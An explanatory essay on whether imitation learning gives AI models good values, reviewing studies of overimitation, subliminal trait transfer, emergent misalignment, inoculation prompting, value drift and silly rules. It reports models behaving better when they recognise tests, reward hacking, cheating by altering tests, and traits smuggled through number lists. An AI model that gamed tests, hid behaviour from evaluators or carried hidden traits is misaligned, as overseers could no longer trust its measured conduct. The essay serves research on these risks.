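Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Reading the Room*. They placed a small language model, the newcomer, in a group with two other models that discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. The group had a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as using the made-up word "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer's message followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning, which helped the newcomer answer correctly. If it didn't, they replied "No response."

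Newcomers that could only look back at earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rules, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. The researchers therefore tried four designs for a separate component that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the rule. One edited each message to resemble the group's, and another first wrote down what the rule seemed to be. The other two also took account of how the group responded to the newcomer.

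They then gave the other models quirks that the group neither required nor punished. In one example, the rule was to include a particular symbol, and the quirks were a second symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The component inferred that every message had to contain all four. In general, the better a newcomer followed the rule, the more quirks it copied. Designs that used the group's responses copied fewer quirks, but still many.

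Wynn and colleagues call this overimitation, but it is closer to the opaque box than the clear one because the newcomer has to work out which of several odd habits gets a reply. Until it does, copying all of them is reasonable. The finding is still informative because the newcomer had evidence it could have used. A message that got a reply without "velmish" would show that the word was unnecessary.

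The scoring also makes the copying look more extensive, because the researchers counted a message as overimitation if it contained any quirk. If a model copied each of three quirks half the time, independently of the others, about 88 per cent of its messages would contain at least one. Many models copied quirks more often than they followed the rule, but this is less striking than it sounds because there was only one rule and there could be several quirks.

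In a further experiment, the newcomer could use no more than 200 words, and the quirks included writing a sonnet before answering. The experimenters told the newcomer and the editing component about the limit. Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and design, and by more than half with the strongest editing model, Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the quirks and ran out of words.

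That is plausible, but the limit could have lowered the scores by itself. It leaves less space for reasoning, and it prevents newcomers from following a rule such as writing more than 400 words, an instruction the paper mentions as a source of rules. Comparing newcomers under the same limit, with and without the quirks that take up a lot of space, would separate the two effects.

Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who they say copy less when copying has a downside. They cite Keupp and colleagues' experiment with the destructive action, but copying there harmed someone else, whereas in the language-model experiment it harmed the copier. Nielsen's 2022 experiment is a closer comparison, because children kept copying even when it put them at a disadvantage. Compared with those children, the models don't look so different.

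The newcomers picked up the quirks from the discussions they were shown, not from training, so this copying may not be a good guide to what a model learns when developers train it to match demonstrations.

### Preferences carried by numbers

Models can also acquire traits that nobody could find by reading the demonstrations. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a liking for an animal to another model through lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

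1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love wolves, for example.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction about wolves.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

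The student picks up the teacher's trait only if both start from the same base model. *Mechanist* (2026) notes that the standard design removes examples that might be related in meaning to the trait, so the transfer is unlikely to come from an obvious hint. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the transfer depends on a few positions in the number lists where teachers with different preferences would tend to write different digits. Hiding those positions from the student mostly stops the transfer.

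Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how the student learns. They used a common technique called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The "rank" of the addition determines how complex a change it can make. Before training, 8.9 per cent of one student's answers mentioned wolves. The figures after training were as follows.

| LoRA rank | Answers mentioning wolves |
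|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

When the researchers adjusted the whole model instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they changed the introductory text the student had seen during training. The student trained with rank-32 LoRA mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the original text and 12.9 per cent without it. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, didn't transfer at all, and neither did any preference they tried with Llama 3.1.

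Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA, and their results support this for the openly available models they studied. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same explanation applies. Even if it does, LoRA is so widely used that the side effect could matter in practice.

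It is also uncertain what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the teachers in earlier experiments all liked the thing being tested, so a student that mentions owls more often may have picked up a liking for owls or just the idea of owls. Training a student on numbers from a teacher that hates owls would help distinguish the two. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may become more likely to name something related to the teacher's favourite instead of the favourite itself. Experimenters who look only for "emerald" after training on an emerald-loving teacher could miss a shift towards other colours.

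### From insecure code to hostile answers

A second effect comes from demonstrations that are openly bad in one narrow way, unlike those in subliminal learning, which appear unrelated to the trait. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also became more likely to express anti-human views and give other harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

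A model trained to imitate can pick up more than the demonstrated behaviour, because the training objective scores it only on the demonstrated situations. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful can match the training examples as well as one that is malicious in general. The examples alone don't determine how the model will generalise, so developers could get either one.

Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect with other narrow sets of examples, including insecure code and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without achieving the task's purpose. Closely matched examples without the bad behaviour didn't produce it. They also found the effect after training on strange but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after training on popular tastes. The result for harmless tastes is hard to explain as the model learning evil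 from evil examples.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on a narrow behaviour gave bad answers to some questions much more often than to others. A model's internal activity when it read a question before that training partly predicted how well-behaved its answer would be afterwards. So the change seems to depend on what was already in the model as well as on the new examples. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether different training schedules could teach the narrow behaviour without the broad change, but found no strong case of this among models that matched the training data equally well.

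Overimitation and emergent misalignment are in one sense opposite problems. A child who copies an adult's unnecessary taps on a puzzle box reproduces too much of what the adult did, while a model trained on insecure code misbehaves in ways that its training examples never showed.

### Changing what the demonstrations teach

Betley and colleagues also found that training on insecure code did much less damage when the examples presented the code as for educational purposes. The same behaviour had a different effect when the framing changed, as with children who hear an adult call a routine "daxing". Tan and colleagues turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. They add to each training example an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they test the model.

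In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model later replied in Spanish with normal capitalisation. When the training data was an even mixture of Spanish and French answers, adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish examples produced a model that replied in French.

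The cloning objective suggests why this could work. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 when nobody has asked for Spanish, its loss is log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, so training pushes it strongly towards Spanish. If an instruction to answer in Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1, and training pushes it much less. The capital letters are still unexpected, so the model still learns to use them.

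The technique also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes. In all three cases, the models learned the narrow behaviour but gave far fewer harmful answers to other questions. For insecure code, a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention flawed code had no such effect, so adding arbitrary text isn't enough.

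The content of the instruction therefore matters, but it's less clear how. A liking for bad recorder music isn't malicious, so an instruction to be evil doesn't obviously make it less surprising. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob spoke Spanish and one called Alice used capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the training examples then worked about as well as mentioning Spanish directly, but "You are Alice" worked less well than mentioning capitals.

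Inoculation also doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour from the model. Tan and colleagues could bring back the harmful answers with a different instruction at test time. The paper words one such instruction as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. The second would be much more worrying, since a developer might include it with good intentions. Inoculating against one habit can also weaken another. GPT-4.1 learned capitals less well after the Spanish instruction, although the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did not have this problem.

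Tan and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on demonstrations. They cite work by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues in which similar instructions led models to exploit badly specified goals less during reinforcement learning.

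## Does the human case suggest that imitation will give AI good values?

Models trained to imitate can pick up bad traits along with useful skills. Children also copy actions that serve no purpose, yet most of them grow up to follow the norms of the people around them. This suggests a hopeful argument about AI:

1. People in every society studied so far are disposed to copy others faithfully, even when an action has no visible purpose.
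2. This disposition helps them take on the norms of their community.
3. AI systems trained on human behaviour also copy it faithfully.
4. These systems should therefore take on human norms.

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose defend something close to the conclusion that imitation will give AI good values. Their essay "AI is easy to control" argues that an AI would learn an ethical code early in training, because basic human values are simple and appear throughout the training data. According to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. Pope also thinks that human values form in ways not very different from deep learning. *How hard a problem is alignment*, another fairly hopeful essay, says its author's estimate of the danger has fallen mainly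 because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them.

None of these writers relies on the first two steps, which come from combining their view with the research on children. Those steps also have problems, because German children who never overimitated passed on arbitrary game rules just as well as children who always did. If the steps are wrong, the argument from human imitation fails, but Pope and Belrose's argument could still be right.

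A more modest argument is that imitation won't be catastrophic. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would want everyone dead if they did, so an accurate imitator of people probably wouldn't cause human extinction. It also wouldn't deliberately do something that no demonstrator would do, whereas a system rewarded for results might find a harmful shortcut that nobody had thought of. Critics reply that some people would subjugate everyone else if they had the power. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that an imitator would have good values, which require more than not wanting to kill everyone.

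### Copying without an "ought"

Many children who copy a useless action also think that other people should perform it. In the "daxing" experiments, some children objected when a puppet left out the useless action, mainly when the puppet had said it would dax. They seem to have learned what daxing required and when the requirement applied.

Behaviour cloning rewards a model only for matching the demonstration, not for learning either of these things. Learning the rule may be a good way to match the demonstration, so a model could learn it anyway. But a close match isn't enough to show that it has.

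The hidden-rule experiments by Wynn and colleagues show that a model can follow a rule without stating it. In the simplest and most reliable of their four designs, a model just edited the newcomer's messages to resemble the group's. The edited messages followed the rule 61 per cent of the time on average. When the small model Qwen3 8B did the editing, they followed the rule "begin with 'gramblix'" 62 per cent of the time but "begin with 'zorbax'" only 2 per cent of the time. A person who understood that every message had to open with a particular nonsense word would find the two rules equally easy. Larger models may do better, since across all the designs Gemma 4 31B followed the rules 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the two weaker models.

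Protest is good evidence that children see a norm, but it is harder to interpret in a language model. People on the internet often tell each other off, so a model can produce "No, you must do it like this" by imitating them. The children had also heard adults correct people, but nobody had shown them an objection to skipping this particular step. A comparable test would fine-tune a model on demonstrations of a new routine, with no corrections in the data, then ask it to comment on an agent that skips a step. If the model objected only when the agent claimed to be performing the routine, it would be making the same distinction as the children.

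### Good norms and bad ones

A model that learned human norms, and thought everyone ought to follow them, would still have good values only if the norms were good. Children in a racially segregated town could learn where they were allowed to sit the same way they learned to hold a fork. Enforcement doesn't filter out bad norms either. Wynn and colleagues cite work by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd which implies that a group can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule by punishing people who break it.

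Children have some protection against this because they don't rely only on copying. For example, they insist less on a useless action when it destroys someone else's property. An AI system would need a similar concern for harm. Optimists can reasonably reply that it could learn this from text, since people write down their objections to bad norms as well as the norms themselves. But whether it does depends on which parts of human behaviour the model learns to favour, which faithful copying doesn't determine.

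One danger is that the model will favour whichever opinion is most common in its training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using American survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They fine-tuned three models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's.

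An ideal cloner would reproduce the mixture. When the models answered directly, they favoured the majority view by more than its share of the training examples, even when the researchers looked at the probabilities of all the answers and not just the most likely one. When the models reasoned first, their answers stayed much closer to the mixture. These are multiple-choice opinions rather than enforced norms, but they show that copying can make a minority view rarer than it was among the demonstrators.

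Imitation also captures norms at one moment. A model trained on the moves of a strong chess program may match its play without learning how the program improved. Similarly, a perfect imitator of people in 1850 would have the attitudes of 1850. To improve on them, it would also need to imitate how people changed their minds in response to arguments and experiences, and to change its own mind in response to new ones.

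### Do brains and language models imitate in the same way?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) accepts part of the hopeful view. He thinks the language models of the time were generally nice and that this was mostly not a cover for a hidden plan. But he attributes their niceness to a kind of learning that human brains don't use and that he expects future AI to rely on much less.

When a language model learns from text that the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to produce "a" in the same context. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A person who watches someone else learns to predict sights and sounds, but those predictions don't by themselves produce the muscle commands needed to act. Byrnes argues that people imitate because they want to, whether or not they know it, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward signals in the brain. For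 example, you may want to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but avoid it if someone you despise does.

Byrnes also describes watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but not that anyone ought to queue. Most people do learn that they ought to, because they have an innate wish to fit in. Byrnes expects future AI to work more like a brain, learning by reinforcement and making its own plans. Without a wish to fit in, it would treat human norms as facts to exploit. He thinks programmers might be able to build something like that wish into the system's rewards, but says nobody yet knows how.

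Byrnes estimates that about 99 per cent of the explanation for a language model's skilled behaviour is that people would do something similar. He illustrates this with partly invented chances of producing a difficult proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning from human feedback | 1% |
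| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 30% |

Getting from the first figure to the last takes about 164 doublings, and predicting text accounts for 156 of them, or 95 per cent. On these figures, most of the model's ability comes from imitation, but its values might not. The last stage involves fewer than five doublings, yet the same increase would raise cheating from 1 per cent of attempts to 30 per cent.

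The research on overimitation partly supports Byrnes's account of human imitation. Children copy more when the adult who demonstrated the action is present, as one would expect if they copy for social reasons. But in a German experiment, most children copied a useless button press by an adult who had just bullied someone. Byrnes can say that these children had an unconscious social motive, but his claim is hard to test if any copying can be explained that way.

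One reader of Byrnes's essay replied that children may absorb norms by growing up among people who take them for granted. The reader drew on Heyes's idea that culture supplies some of our mental tools, and suggested that object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, might be one. Byrnes answered that newly hatched chicks behave as if they understand this without having met another animal. He added that people in every culture know they could be mean or dishonest, so kindness can't be something they have never questioned. The reader largely conceded, but still thought that culture might shape people's social motives.

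Leibo and colleagues (2024) offer a more serious challenge in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They propose that people often decide what to do by completing a pattern, in effect asking what someone like them does in a situation like this. Language models also complete patterns, so if Leibo and colleagues are right, people and language models have more in common than Byrnes thinks, and the comparison in the third step looks stronger.

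The theory doesn't imply that imitation will give AI good values, because what counts as appropriate depends on the group and the setting. A joke that is fine among friends may be out of place at work, and a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service one. A system could be very good at behaving appropriately and still do terrible things in a community that approves of them.

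The disagreement is also about what future AI will be like. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expects developers would use language models as components of the kind of system Byrnes describes, and he thinks many safety techniques would carry over. If he is right, future systems may start with many copied norms, and much would depend on how later training changes those norms.

### Behaviour under observation

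Children copy more when the adult stays in the room, so their copying can look more firmly established than it is. AI systems can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on training intended to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition made them behave better.

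Suppose a model recognises four out of five tests as tests, and misbehaves in 1 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2.8 per cent, although the rate in ordinary use could be 10 per cent.

The similarity doesn't go much further. Children probably respond to a watching adult because they want something from that person, such as approval or company. A model might behave better in a test because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar situations, or because its training data described how AI systems should behave in tests. Neither explanation requires the model to want a good relationship with the tester. Byrnes points out that when developers penalise only the bad behaviour they detect, a model earns the same reward for avoiding detection as for avoiding the behaviour. A child could also learn to avoid detection, but a model that learned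 this would pass every test it recognised.

### What later training does to copied norms

Developers often follow imitation with reinforcement learning. Many include a penalty for moving too far from the model that imitation produced. If π₀(*y*) is the earlier model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) is the reward for that answer, then the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives *y* a probability proportional to

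π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model does a task honestly 90 per cent of the time and cheats 10 per cent of the time, and cheating earns one extra point of reward. When β is 1, the best trade-off is to cheat about 23 per cent of the time. When β is 0.1, it is to cheat more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A strong penalty can therefore preserve most of a copied norm, while a weak one lets the reward override it.

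Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how models' positions change at each stage of training. They asked models 550 questions about 11 topics and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the models' positions quickly, and the effect depended on the examples. Llama-3-3B's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points after training on one set of examples. With another set, it rose by only 1 point, while the share of supporting answers rose by 15. The first set contained conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers, and Llama-3-3B probably learned to do the same.

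The researchers then used three methods to train models on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. PPO is reinforcement learning with the kind of penalty described above. DPO trains the model directly on the pairs but still compares it with its earlier version. SimPO omits that comparison. The table shows the change in supportive answers, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
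|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is hard to accept for a rise of 27 points. SimPO had the largest effect on all three topics. One might expect this because SimPO doesn't tie the model to its earlier version, but three topics are too few to establish this.

They suggest that changes were limited because the better and worse answers usually expressed similar values. When they made pairs of answers with clearly contrasting values, training on those pairs could change the model's values, though the result depended on the training method. So copied values may survive later training mainly because that training doesn't favor different ones.

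Liu and colleagues found that some copied preferences survived even when later training pushed against them. They first fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B to agree with Democratic or Republican majorities to different degrees. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the preference, however strong it had been. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to undo a strong preference. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, some models stayed unbalanced whatever mixture the researchers used.

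GRPO samples several answers to a question and learns from the differences in their rewards. If the model gives the other side's answer once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight samples will include it less than 1 per cent of the time. When all eight answers are the same, GRPO has no differences to learn from. This would help preserve a good norm, but would also make a bad one hard to remove.

Opinion surveys give a model little incentive to cheat, unlike tasks where a program checks the result. For example, a model might be able to pass a program's tests by altering them instead of writing working code. Byrnes expects training on such tasks to make deception more common, partly because users had reported that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues otherwise, presenting experiments and a theoretical account in which reinforcement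 learning with checkable rewards improved reasoning without weakening safety.

Both could be right, since a model may still refuse dangerous requests yet cheat on a coding task when cheating is rewarded. Byrnes's critics note that Anthropic's Claude 4 exploited flawed rewards much less than Claude 3.7 after the company worked on the problem. He replies that developers can correct cheating they can see, but he worries about a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm. Good results on ordinary tests can't rule out such a system, so his argument has to rest on how these systems learn.

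### Learning from pointless rules

Reinforcement learning can also teach agents to follow norms without demonstrations to copy. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had artificial agents gather berries in a game. Some berries were poisonous, but the harm came later, so the agents had trouble connecting it with what they had eaten. They were better at learning to avoid the poisonous berries when eating them was taboo and other agents punished it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness.

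The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey the taboos, and did better in the middle stages of learning, even though one would expect a pointless rule to waste effort. In the version published in 2022, Köster and colleagues explain that the extra rule gave the agents more practice at enforcement. If agents break the poison taboo five times a day and the harmless one 20 times, they get 25 chances a day to learn when to punish, instead of five.

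An earlier theoretical paper, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), argues that such "silly rules" can make a system of norms more robust and easier to understand. Suppose a newcomer thinks a town is equally likely to be strict, with people objecting to 80 per cent of violations, or lax, with people objecting to 20 per cent. Seeing someone object to one violation raises the probability that the town is strict to 80 per cent, and seeing objections to three violations in a row raises it to about 98 per cent. Theft may be too rare to provide this evidence, but people break rules about greetings and clothing every day, and the newcomer can learn from how others respond whether they are likely to enforce the rules that matter.

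This gives children a possible reason to take useless actions seriously, though neither paper tested overimitation. It also suggests that an AI system shouldn't dismiss a custom just because it has no direct benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think AI systems may need to represent silly rules to fit into human societies. To use these rules as evidence, a system would have to detect which customs people enforce, and the language models in Wynn's experiments did this poorly.

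The berry experiment doesn't show that enforcement produces good values. Agents learned to punish others for eating something harmless, and would presumably have learned to punish a kind act if the game had made it taboo. They may also have obeyed the taboo only to avoid punishment. Removing the punishers after training would help show whether the agents had learned anything more lasting, especially if they kept learning and could discover that eating the harmless berries no longer led to punishment.
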